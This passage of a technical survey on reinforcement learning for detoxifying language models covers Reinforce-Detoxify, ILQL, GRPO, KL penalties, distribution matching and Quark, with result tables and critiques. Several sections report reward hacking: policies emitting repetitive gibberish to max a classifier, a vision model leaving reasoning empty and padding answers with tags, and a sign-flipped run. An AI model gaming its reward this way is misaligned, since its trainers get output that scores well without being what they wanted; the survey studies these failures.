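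Peng and colleagues call this a policy gradient method, but it isn't REINFORCE. REINFORCE with a baseline gives a bad sample a negative weight, which makes its words less likely. Here, every weight is positive. If L is the loss on the generated sentence's own words, a larger weight would make unacceptable sentences more likely. The formula makes more sense if the target words come from a human-written sentence. Peng and colleagues call the targets "ground truth" but don't say where they come from.

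They also replaced the classifier with one for toxic comments. For these runs they prepared two versions of GPT-2, one fine-tuned only on toxic comments and one on an equal mix of toxic and non-toxic ones. Crowd workers judged the output, with at least three labels per sentence. The table gives the percentage of unacceptable or toxic sentences before and after training with the classifier:

| Text used for the first fine-tuning | Classifier's labels | People's labels | Perplexity |
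|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories | 64 → 26 | 58 → 23 | 81 → 83 |
| Plot points from popular fiction | 81 → 59 | 73 → 53 | 34 → 32 |
| Science fiction summaries | 35 → 16 | 27 → 18 | 24 → 25 |
| Toxic comments only | 59 → 28 | 57 → 31 | 55 → 62 |
| Toxic and non-toxic comments | 38 → 25 | 33 → 29 | 51 → 60 |

People confirmed most of the improvement for the stories and for the model that started from toxic comments alone. On the mixed comments, the classifier measured a drop of 13 percentage points, but people found a drop of only 4. With 200 test sentences, the standard error of the 4-point drop is about 5 points, so it may be due to chance. The classifier was also less accurate on generated toxic-comment text (87%) than on comments from its own test set (94%).

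Perplexity hardly changed in the story runs but rose by 14% and 19% in the two toxicity runs. The tests were small, with only about 50 sentences for two of the story collections.

### Reinforce-Detoxify: a classifier that also recognises identity groups

Faal and colleagues used PPO to train a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, in a method they called Reinforce-Detoxify. They wanted to avoid a known side effect of detoxification. Toxicity classifiers often treat words such as "Muslim" or "Black" as signs of toxicity because many abusive comments contain them, so a policy that learns from such a classifier may stop writing about these groups or write about them badly.

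Their reward classifier is a BERT model with 110 million parameters, which learned six tasks from the Civil Comments data:

1. whether the comment is toxic
2. the type of toxicity, such as a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity
3. which genders it mentions
4. which religions it mentions
5. which races or ethnicities it mentions
6. which sexual orientations it mentions

All six tasks share the main network, and each has its own output layer. The network is trained to recognise a mention of a religion as a separate fact in the hope that it will rely less on such mentions as evidence of toxicity. Training consisted of two passes over tasks 2 to 6, then three passes over all six. Only the toxicity output supplies the reward.

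For the toxicity task, Faal and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its label was at least 0.5 and as non-toxic if it was exactly 0. They left out the roughly 396,000 comments in between, so the task had no borderline cases, although a policy may well produce borderline text.

A classifier that learned only task 1 detected toxicity with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.71, and adding the extra tasks raised these to 0.89 and 0.90. However, these figures cover toxic comments in general and don't measure whether the classifier wrongly flagged fewer comments that mention minorities. Faal and colleagues also didn't report training a policy against the single-task classifier, so the effect of the extra tasks on the language model is unknown.

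#### How the training worked

For each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, the policy wrote a continuation of up to 20 tokens by random sampling. It also wrote a greedy continuation, taking the most likely token at every step. The reward of the greedy text served as the baseline:

advantage = reward of the sampled text − reward of the greedy text

If the greedy continuation gets a reward of 0.7 and the sampled one gets 0.2, the advantage is −0.5 and the update makes the sampled text less likely. This baseline adapts to each prompt and needs no value network, but it requires generating an extra continuation and scoring it with the classifier. It can also be a poor estimate of the average reward, since the greedy continuation may score much higher or lower than a typical sample.

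Faal and colleagues set the clipping range to ε = 0.1 and made two passes over each batch. They used an adaptive KL penalty with a target of 18 nats. Over 20 tokens, that is 0.9 nats per token, so the policy gives the tokens it generates on average about 2.5 times the probability that the original GPT-2 gives them.

#### Toxicity results

They tested on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts, sampling 20 continuations for each. They scored the continuations with Perspective rather than the reward classifier, although both were trained on Jigsaw's data.

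| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.642 | 0.700 | 0.357 | 0.234 |
| DAPT | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.287 | 0.139 |
| PPLM | 0.606 | 0.657 | 0.426 | 0.337 |
| DExperts | 0.684 | 0.668 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | 0.174 | 0.040 | 0.118 | 0.005 |

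On toxic prompts, 70% of GPT-2's sets of 20 continuations contained at least one toxic text, compared with 4% for Reinforce-Detoxify. This reduction is very large, but the comparison with the other methods is less convincing because the steering methods may not have been running at their best. In that comparison, DExperts slightly raised the expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts, and PPLM increased toxicity on non-toxic prompts. Yet when Wu and colleagues tested DExperts, which Liu and colleagues developed, it clearly reduced toxicity.

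#### Identity groups and fluency

For identity groups, Faal and colleagues used BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia about people of different genders, races and religions, among other topics. They again drew 20 continuations per prompt:

| Subject of the prompts | Toxicity probability, GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, Reinforce-Detoxify | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, Reinforce-Detoxify |
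|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.525 | 0.022 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 0.434 | 0.020 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 0.374 | 0.018 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 0.447 | 0.018 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 0.375 | 0.034 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 0.430 | 0.020 | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religion | 0.453 | 0.020 | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity fell to a few per cent for every group, and the gap between African and European Americans disappeared. The rate for Asian Americans was now nearly twice that for the other racial groups. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.46–0.53 to 0.21–0.24. These measures don't show whether the model still wrote about the groups, since a policy that switches to a harmless subject would also score well.

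Perplexity stayed within about 10% of GPT-2's for every group except religion, where it rose by 34%. Faal and colleagues write that their model beat DAPT on perplexity for all identities, but in their figures its perplexity was higher than DAPT's for men (76.2 against 75.6) and religion (95.1 against 77.3). They also mention diversity scores, but the table they refer to contains only perplexity. They didn't report perplexity for RealToxicityPrompts or ask people to judge fluency.

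They did publish continuations of five prompts from a policy they trained without the KL penalty. Most broke down into repetition, such as "cour cour cour". With the penalty, the continuations were mostly readable, though some phrases were odd, such as "He was taking a down policy."

### Learning from a fixed set of scored comments

PPO has to generate and score new text throughout training, while offline methods learn from a fixed collection of text scored once. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) tested the offline approach on 4 million Reddit comments. It used OpenAI's toxicity filter to assign rewards of 0 to non-toxic comments, −5 to moderately toxic ones and −10 to toxic ones.

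ILQL trains a network to estimate two quantities. Q is the reward to expect at the end of the comment if a particular token comes next, and V is the reward to expect from the text so far. Training works backwards from the end of each comment, because the Q of one token should match the V of the text that includes it. ILQL also moves V towards the values of the better tokens in the data instead of the average. An extra term in the loss lowers Q for tokens that the data doesn't contain in that position, since the network has no evidence about them.

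ILQL doesn't use these estimates to update the language model. It uses them during generation to reweight each token:

new weight = P(token) × e^(w × (Q − V))

P comes from a GPT-2 model that Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on the same comments, and w sets how strongly the advantage, Q − V, changes the token probabilities. In one violent comment, the token "ripped" had an advantage of −1.6, which reduces its weight to 20% of the original value when w = 1 and to 0.2% when w = 4. This is similar to steering with DExperts, except that the steering signal is learned from rewards.

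Snell and colleagues compared ILQL with ordinary fine-tuning on all comments and with filtered fine-tuning, which uses only the non-toxic ones. They also estimated entropy, which measures how varied the output is:

| Method | Average reward | Entropy in nats | Comments that people called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all comments | −3.51 | 138 | 43 of 159 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −0.74 | 81 | 12 of 158 |
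| ILQL, w = 4 | −0.47 | 151 | 4 of 164 |
| ILQL, w = 8 | −0.12 | 79 | Not tested |
| ILQL, w = 32 | 0.00 | 2 | 0 of 164 |

The model scored perfectly at w = 32, but its comments had almost no variety. Its entropy of two nats is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely comments. ILQL at w = 8 is the fairest comparison with filtered fine-tuning because their entropies are almost equal, and its toxicity penalty was about six times smaller. ILQL at w = 4 was both less toxic and more varied than filtered fine-tuning.

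Snell and colleagues think ILQL does better because it learns from bad examples and averages over noisy labels. Filtered fine-tuning copies every comment that passes the filter, including those that passed by luck. To test this, they replaced each reward of −5 with either 0 or −10 at random. Filtered fine-tuning's average reward fell from −0.74 to −1.61, while that of ILQL at w = 8 fell only from −0.12 to −0.23.

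A simpler version of ILQL, in which V is the plain average, also reached a perfect toxicity score. At the highest strength, its entropy was 0.03 nats, so it wrote practically the same thing every time. Its similarity to real replies was zero on every measure, which suggests it was producing empty comments.

Another offline method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of texts and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists toxicity probabilities for GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts of 0.254 for the original model, 0.044 with PPO and 0.026 with DPO. However, DPO's text is less varied than PPO's and has higher perplexity (21.6 against 14.3).

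These figures are only a rough guide because the list seems to combine different test conditions. Its expected maximum toxicity for PPLM (0.520) matches Liu and colleagues' result, but its figure for plain GPT-2 (0.385) is far below theirs.

### GRPO and rewriting toxic comments

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) returns to sampling during training, but replaces PPO's value network with a comparison within a group. The policy writes several outputs for the same input, and the advantage of each is

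A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an output gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a KL penalty.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, used GRPO to train a model to rewrite toxic comments politely without changing their meaning. In the earlier experiments, the model continued a prompt and had no message to preserve. Their reward adds a classifier's weighted non-toxic probability to a measure of how similar the rewrite is in meaning to the original. Without the similarity term, the policy could get a high reward by replacing every insult with an unrelated pleasantry.

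They first fine-tuned a model on 20% of a dataset of toxic comments with human rewrites, removing pairs whose meanings differed too much. GRPO then used all the toxic comments in the training set, but none of the human rewrites. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 671 test comments. The joint score multiplies the three other measures for each comment and averages the products:

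| Training | Non-toxic (%) | Similar meaning | Fluent (%) | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 58.3 | 52.4 | 99.0 | 30.2 |
| GRPO only | 78.1 | 70.2 | 96.9 | 52.7 |
| Fine-tuning on all human rewrites | 86.1 | 83.1 | 93.1 | 65.4 |
| Fine-tuning on 20%, then GRPO | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |
| Human rewrites | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |

GRPO needed the initial fine-tuning to work well. Without it, the model still refused to rewrite 99 of the 671 comments, and Yu and colleagues counted refusals as failures. On comments from other sources, the combined method also did better than ordinary fine-tuning, raising the joint score from 44.5 to 51.3 on one dataset and from 68.7 to 72.7 on another. On the main test, fluency, which was not part of the reward, was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues found that the model handled implied insults poorly,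 partly because the training data contained few of them.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences in reward when most outputs are already harmless. Suppose four outputs earn rewards of 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.20. Their advantages are +0.69, +0.34, +0.69 and −1.71. If the rewards are instead 0.990, 0.989, 0.990 and 0.983, the advantages are the same. A difference of 0.007, which may be only classifier noise, then has as much influence as a real insult. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

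### Memory, tuning and stability

The methods differ in how many models they must hold in memory during training. A frozen model needs one stored number per parameter, while a model being trained with the common Adam optimizer needs about four: the parameter, its gradient and two running averages.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen or copied models | New text per prompt | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
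| REINFORCE with a running average | Policy | Reference model, classifier | One continuation | Noisy updates |
| PPO with a value network | Policy, value network | Reference model, classifier | One continuation, used several times | Many settings to tune |
| PPO with a greedy baseline | Policy | Reference model, classifier | Two continuations | Baseline rests on a single text |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference model, classifier | A group of continuations | No signal when rewards are equal |
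| ILQL | Language model, value network | Slowly updated copy of the value network | None | Little variety at high strength |

If all the models are the same size, PPO with a value network stores about 10 numbers per parameter, and the versions without one store about 6, not counting memory for intermediate calculations. A remote classifier such as Perspective takes up no local memory. ILQL took about twice as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning in Snell and colleagues' experiments, and it needs two models to generate text.

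Ahmadian and colleagues argue that much of PPO's complexity is unnecessary for language models. PPO's designers tested it on networks that start from random parameters, where a bad update can ruin training. A pretrained language model puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less erratic. In their experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of each batch on average, and turning it off made no meaningful difference. A basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a method's output is preferred. But the rewards came from models of human preferences, so the results may not carry over fully to toxicity classifiers.

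## Keeping the model close to its original with a KL penalty

A policy gradient keeps making high-scoring text more likely, with no built-in stopping point. The best policy for a prompt puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, since probability anywhere else lowers the average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

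The collapse would happen even with a perfect classifier. If "Have a lovely day" were the least toxic sentence in English, the optimal policy would write only that sentence. One best answer may be enough for a task such as translation, but Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution still shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor.

Their result depends on a single text having the highest reward. Under a yes/no reward, a vast number of harmless texts share the top score of 1, and any mixture of them is optimal. A model that always produces the same harmless sentence therefore scores as well as one that keeps the full variety of the original model's harmless output.

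Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy against a sentiment classifier without a KL penalty and published samples from it. The policy produced the same continuation after passages about a woman in love, a dress and an exploded aircraft: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave this policy's texts average log-odds of about 8, or a 99.97% chance of being positive.

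They also tried an entropy bonus, which adds reward for unpredictable output. Their target of 30 nats over 24 tokens equals choosing among about 3.5 equally likely tokens at each step. The continuations now differed from one another, but they scored just as high and were still gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Variety alone doesn't keep text readable, so training also needs a standard for ordinary text, which the original language model provides.

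### The penalised reward

Let π be the policy, π₀ the reference model and r(y) the classifier reward for a text y. Training with a KL penalty replaces r(y) with

R(y) = r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a text, the logarithm is about 3.0 nats, and β = 0.1 turns that into a charge of 0.30. A text that has become less likely earns a small bonus. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own texts is the KL divergence:

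KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

In practice, the program computes the penalty for each token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual arrangement, which applies the reward at the last token and a penalty at every token. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gave it 0.1, the penalty for that token is β × ln 3, or 0.11 at β = 0.1. Computing the penalties requires running the reference model over the finished text, but no extra generation.

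Unlike the classifier's score, the penalty depends on the policy, which would normally add another term to the gradient. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, show that this term averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, which is also why subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. An ordinary policy gradient therefore works with R in place of r.

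The penalty is much harsher on adding text than on removing it. The divergence is infinite if the policy writes something the reference model would never write. But if the policy only stops writing certain texts and keeps the rest in their old proportions, the divergence is ln(1/q), where q is the share of the reference model's output that remains. If half of the output is toxic, removing it produces a divergence of only 0.69 nats.

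### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has a known optimum:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all texts and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues stated this formula without deriving it, and the paper by Korbak and colleagues on distribution matching supplies a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

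r(y) = β ln π*(y) − β ln π₀(y) + β ln Z

Substituting this into R(y) cancels the reference model's probability:

R(y) = β ln Z − β ln(π(y) / π*(y))

The average of R over the policy's texts is therefore β ln Z − β KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

Suppose a prompt has three possible continuations. The reference model gives the polite one a probability of 0.60, the rude one 0.39 and a string of gibberish 0.01. The classifier's rewards are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.99, so it wrongly rates the gibberish best. With β = 0.1, the unscaled weights are:

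- polite: 0.60 × e⁹ = 4,862
- rude: 0.39 × e¹ = 1.06
- gibberish: 0.01 × e^9.9 = 199

Dividing by their sum, 5,062, gives the third row of this table:

| Policy | Polite | Rude | Gibberish | Average reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.59 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 76% | 22% | 1.4% | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 96% | 0.02% | 3.9% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
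| Optimum, β = 0.02 | 40% | about 0 | 60% | 0.95 | 2.29 |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | 0.7% | about 0 | 99.3% | 0.99 | 4.53 |
| Optimum, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.99 | 4.61 |

A β of 1 leaves much of the rudeness in place, and a β of 0.1 removes nearly all of it. Below about 0.022, gibberish becomes more likely than the polite continuation, because its reward is 0.09 higher and the penalty is then too weak to offset this, even though gibberish started out 60 times less likely. The average reward rises in every row as the penalty weakens, so it can't be used to detect the shift to gibberish.

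### The mock-sentiment experiment

Real training may not reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured how far it falls short in their "mock sentiment" task, where the reward was the sentiment classifier's log-odds that a text is a positive review. The policy, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on books, read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more.

The task was "mock" because the classifier could also stand in for a human labeller, always choosing the continuation it scored highest. Training with a reward model fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices worked nearly as well as training with direct access to the classifier.

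We can't compute the optimum exactly, because that would require summing over every possible text, but we can estimate it from its formula. Ziegler and colleagues drew many continuations from the reference model and took the weighted average of their rewards, with weight e^(r/β) for each. They repeated this for different values of β to trace a curve of the highest reward available at each KL divergence.

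The trained policies also earned more reward the further they moved from the original model, but their text became less natural. After 2 million training continuations, the length of the main experiments, they were still well below the curve, meaning they had drifted further than their reward required. Longer training closed most of the gap, so the result depended on the amount of training as well as on β.

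The estimate breaks down at large divergences. A policy 8 nats from the reference model can concentrate on texts that the reference model produces roughly once in 3,000 samples, and at 20 nats, once in 485 million. Ziegler and colleagues saw that rewards kept rising at these divergences but had no optimum to compare them with.

### Adjusting β during training

Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences for the same β. To make runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

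e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the relative error of 0.5 is capped at 0.2, and the penalty coefficient β rises by 2%. At 9 nats, the error is −0.1, and β falls by 1%. Since no single update changes β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used targets of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, but fixed values of β for summarisation.

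Instead of fixing β, the penalty per unit of drift from the original model, an experimenter can set a target amount of drift and let a controller adjust β to reach it. This is useful with toxicity classifiers because the scale of the reward matters less. If the experimenter switches the reward from probabilities to log-odds, the controller raises β to compensate.

However, the controller also lowers β when the KL divergence from the reference model is below the target, so it encourages drift that may be unnecessary. Faal and colleagues' target of 18 nats would let a policy concentrate on about one in 66 million of the original model's texts. Removing toxic continuations needs much less, since dropping even half of all output takes only 0.69 nats.

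### The run with the wrong sign

An accident in the same project showed that the penalty can keep text coherent even when the reward is wrong. A code change flipped the sign of the reward in a run that used human feedback. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had ended.

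This account makes sense if one flip reversed the entire penalised reward, including the penalty, and the other restored the penalty's sign, since a penalty with the wrong sign should reward drift. Training would then have maximised −r − β × KL, whose optimum is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(−r(y)/β). In the example above with β = 0.1, that policy would write the rude continuation 99.9% of the time and almost never the gibberish.

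The penalty had kept the text fluent, but it did not protect against a reward that favoured the worst content. OpenAI suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any labeller stop a training run.

### Earlier uses in music, chemistry and dialogue

Natasha Jaques and others had adapted the penalty from control theory. In their 2017 experiments on melodies, they divided the reward by a constant c and subtracted the KL divergence, so c set the relative strength of the penalty, as β does.

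For comparison, they trained a network on the rules of music theory alone. The original network gave this network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or about 1 in 38. Since there were 38 possible notes and actions, the melodies were almost random by the original network's standards. The networks trained on both the rules and the original network's probabilities stayed closer to the original, and still cut the share of notes in overly repetitive passages from 63% to almost zero.

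In the molecule experiment, the KL penalty did little to discourage carbon-rich molecules, because carbon was very common in the original network's output. While designing the reward, Jaques and colleagues found that a model could exploit it by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon atoms, and they added penalties for both by hand. The final model still favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules, and the average drug-likeness of its molecules fell from 0.68 to 0.42, although drug-likeness was part of the reward.

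In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to chatbots. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and bots, then trained new bots offline, rewarding signs of people's enjoyment such as cheerful replies, long conversations and typed laughter. They also rewarded the bots for asking questions.

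Without the penalty, a bot learned to ask a question at every turn and to use the maximum of 30 tokens, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?" Two versions with the penalty wrote polite, cheerful and mostly plausible sentences. On seven-point scales, people rated these two versions 3.24 and 3.73 for fluency, and 2.38 and 2.33 for quality. They rated the bot without the penalty 2.36 for fluency and 1.87 for quality.

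These gains are relative to reinforcement learning without a penalty. Compared with the original chatbot, the trained bots drew more positive reactions from people but did not get better quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues attributed this to rewards that didn't fully capture what makes a good conversation.

### The Bayesian interpretation

In their paper on Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty is more than a safety measure added to reinforcement learning. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. The formula for π* does the same, with the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. On this view, the experimenter first chooses a target distribution and then a way to approximate it, such as PPO with a KL penalty, steering during generation, or discarding bad samples.

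The match with Bayes' rule is exact when β is 1 and the reward is ln p, where p is the probability that a text is harmless. The evidence term e^(ln p) is then p itself. Treating the three rewards in the earlier example as probabilities gives:

- polite: 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.540, or 92% after rescaling
- rude: 0.39 × 0.1 = 0.039, or 7%
- gibberish: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, or 2%

These are the probabilities of each continuation given that the text is harmless, if the classifier is right.

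With any other β, the evidence becomes p^(1/β). A β of 0.1 raises p to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each called the text harmless. But there is only one classifier, so its errors also count ten times. At β = 0.01, gibberish rises to 99.6%. The Bayesian view explains the form of the optimum, but most practical settings are far from ordinary Bayesian updating. The paper on distribution matching itself describes β as lacking a clear meaning.

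Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their account takes the reward as given, even though a policy can exploit errors in the reward, and that it offers little help with choosing β. They also acknowledge that it doesn't explain why reward during RLHF rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, as Yuntao Bai and others reported in 2022.

The formula for the optimum goes some way towards explaining that pattern. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's texts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Weighting them by e^(r/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

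gain in reward = σ × √(2 × KL)

Moving the policy 2 nats from the original model thus raises the reward by two standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes 8 nats. This describes the best policy for each β, but Bai and others measured a policy throughout training, when it may not have been optimal.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works because it matches a target distribution, rather than because it maximises reward. They argue that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. The first claim is too general, since several later projects successfully trained models on mathematics without a KL penalty.

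### Distribution matching without reinforcement learning

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, start from the target itself. The experimenter lists requirements, and the target is the distribution that meets them with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. If every text must pass a test, the solution is

p(x) = π₀(x) × b(x) / Z

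where b(x) is 1 for texts that pass and 0 for the rest. For detoxification, b(x) could be 1 when the toxicity score is below 0.5. The target is then the original model with its toxic texts removed and everything else in the same proportions. Unlike the optimum under a reward between 0 and 1, it gives no advantage to a text that scores 0.01 over one that scores 0.30.

The Bayesian paper uses a ban on curse words as its example of such a filter but reverses the definition, setting b(x) = 1 if the text contains a curse, which describes a model that always curses. Korbak's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, repeats the error. Khalifa and colleagues give the correct definition.

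Their method can also set requirements for the output as a whole, such as that half of all texts mention a woman. A reward that scores one text at a time can't express this directly. The method instead multiplies the probability of each text that mentions a woman by a constant factor. If 20% of the original model's texts do so, the odds have to rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the factor is 4. In general, the method finds the factors by drawing samples from the original model and adjusting the factors until the reweighted averages meet the requirements.

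The next step trains the policy to approximate the target. The program samples texts from a proposal model, initially the original model, and trains the policy to make each text more likely, weighting it by its unscaled target probability divided by its probability under the proposal. With a yes/no test, this ratio is at first b(x), so training begins as ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's samples that pass. The policy becomes the new proposal when it gets closer to the target than the current proposal is.

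This procedure minimises KL(p, π), whereas penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL(π, π*). KL(p, π) averages over the target's texts, so it heavily penalises a policy that leaves some of them out. KL(π, π*) averages over the policy's own texts, so the penalty for producing only some of the acceptable texts is comparatively small.

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues added a baseline to the method. This makes a sample's weight positive if the text is more probable under the target than under the policy, and negative if it is less probable. The updates shrink as the policy approaches the target, whereas an unpenalised policy gradient keeps raising the reward.

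They compared four methods on a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, with six tests such as including the word "amazing" or getting a positive result from a sentiment classifier:

- **REINFORCE** soon passed the tests but moved far from GPT-2 and lost much of its variety.
- **The penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues** limited the drift, but variety still fell and training was very unstable.
- **Distribution matching** stayed closer to GPT-2 and kept more variety.
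- **Distribution matching with the baseline** did better still and trained more smoothly.

The group that developed distribution matching ran the comparison, and none of the tests concerned toxicity. One of the measures, closeness to the target distribution, is also what the method optimises. The method's advantage in variety is more persuasive because the group measured variety separately.

Distribution matching is slow when the required feature is rare. GPT-2 uses "amazing" in about one text in 10,000, so an early batch of 256 samples has a 2.5% chance of containing an example. With that batch size, the version with a baseline needed a million samples before half of its texts included the word, and the version without one never reached half. Detoxification should be easier in this respect, since most continuations are already harmless.

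### What the penalty cannot correct

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it has no information about whether the classifier is right. Dividing the optimum's probabilities for two texts, a and b, makes this clear:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Training shifts probability according to differences in reward, whether they reflect real toxicity or a classifier's mistake. Suppose a classifier gives harmless sentences about Muslims a reward 0.3 lower than similar sentences about other people. At β = 0.1, the optimum makes them about 20 times rarer, relative to the others, than in the original model. The penalty won't prevent this, because removing a small group of texts adds very little divergence. A larger β would weaken both the bias and the detoxification.

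The penalty protects best against errors on text that the reference model finds very unlikely, such as "easily easily easily". It protects much less against errors on ordinary text. The carbon-rich molecules were one example, and bland or evasive sentences could be another in detoxification.

Because the KL divergence is an average, it can also be low when a policy occasionally produces bad output. If the reference model gives a string of gibberish a probability of e^−60, a policy that writes that string in 1% of its continuations and otherwise copies the reference model has a divergence of only about 0.54 nats.

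### KL penalties in 2025 and 2026

Training on human preferences generally still includes the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) calls it typical of RLHF. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), says the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, but can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

Many projects that train models to reason have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. It argues that learning to write long chains of reasoning takes a model far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the others that dropped it, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large gains.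 In a test by the Skywork-OR1 team, the penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence was almost zero, and scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving.

Other results show that the choice depends on the task. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that the penalty made only a small difference for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Without it, three training methods raised average accuracy on mathematics from 41% to 53–54%.

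In *APO* (2025), which trained models that also read images, removing the penalty sped up learning at first, but performance later declined. The penalised model did better on general tests throughout. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. Its model also hacked the reward by leaving the reasoning part of its answers empty, and when the researchers added a reward for length, it padded some answers with extra formatting tags.

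Some projects keep the penalty but change the reference model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates it periodically during training. Much like PPO's clipping, the penalty then limits drift between updates but not total drift from the original model.

The case for dropping the KL penalty is strongest when a program can check the answer, because it is then hard for nonsense to earn a reward. But a toxicity classifier is a learned model that can give a high reward to text no one would want, so training against it is more like RLHF than like training on math problems.

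## Training on samples sorted by reward (Quark)

Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the classifier's score to label each sample, whereas a policy gradient uses it to weight each sample. Quark sorts the language model's own samples by reward, marks each one with a symbol for its rank, and trains the model on all of them, including the toxic ones, with the ordinary next-token objective. To get harmless text, a user then puts the symbol for the top rank in front of the prompt.

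Lu and colleagues describe this as "unlearning" toxicity. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word often means removing the influence of particular documents from a trained model. Quark instead changes how the model behaves when given the top symbol, and the same model still produces worse output when given other symbols.

### The algorithm

The symbols are control tokens: K new entries in the model's vocabulary, each with a vector that training adjusts. The procedure is:

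1. Draw a continuation of each training prompt from the original model, score it, and store the prompt, continuation and reward in a pool.
2. Sort the whole pool by reward and cut it into K groups of equal size.
3. Put each group's control token in front of its prompts, and train the model to make the stored continuations more likely in that context.
4. Draw new continuations with the top group's token in front of each prompt, score them and add them to the pool.
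5. Return to step 2.

In step 3, the program picks a group at random, then a sample from that group. For a continuation y of prompt x from group k, training maximises

ln π(y | k, x) − β × Σ KLₜ

where the sum runs over the positions t in the continuation, and

KLₜ = Σ π₀(v) × ln(π₀(v) / π(v))

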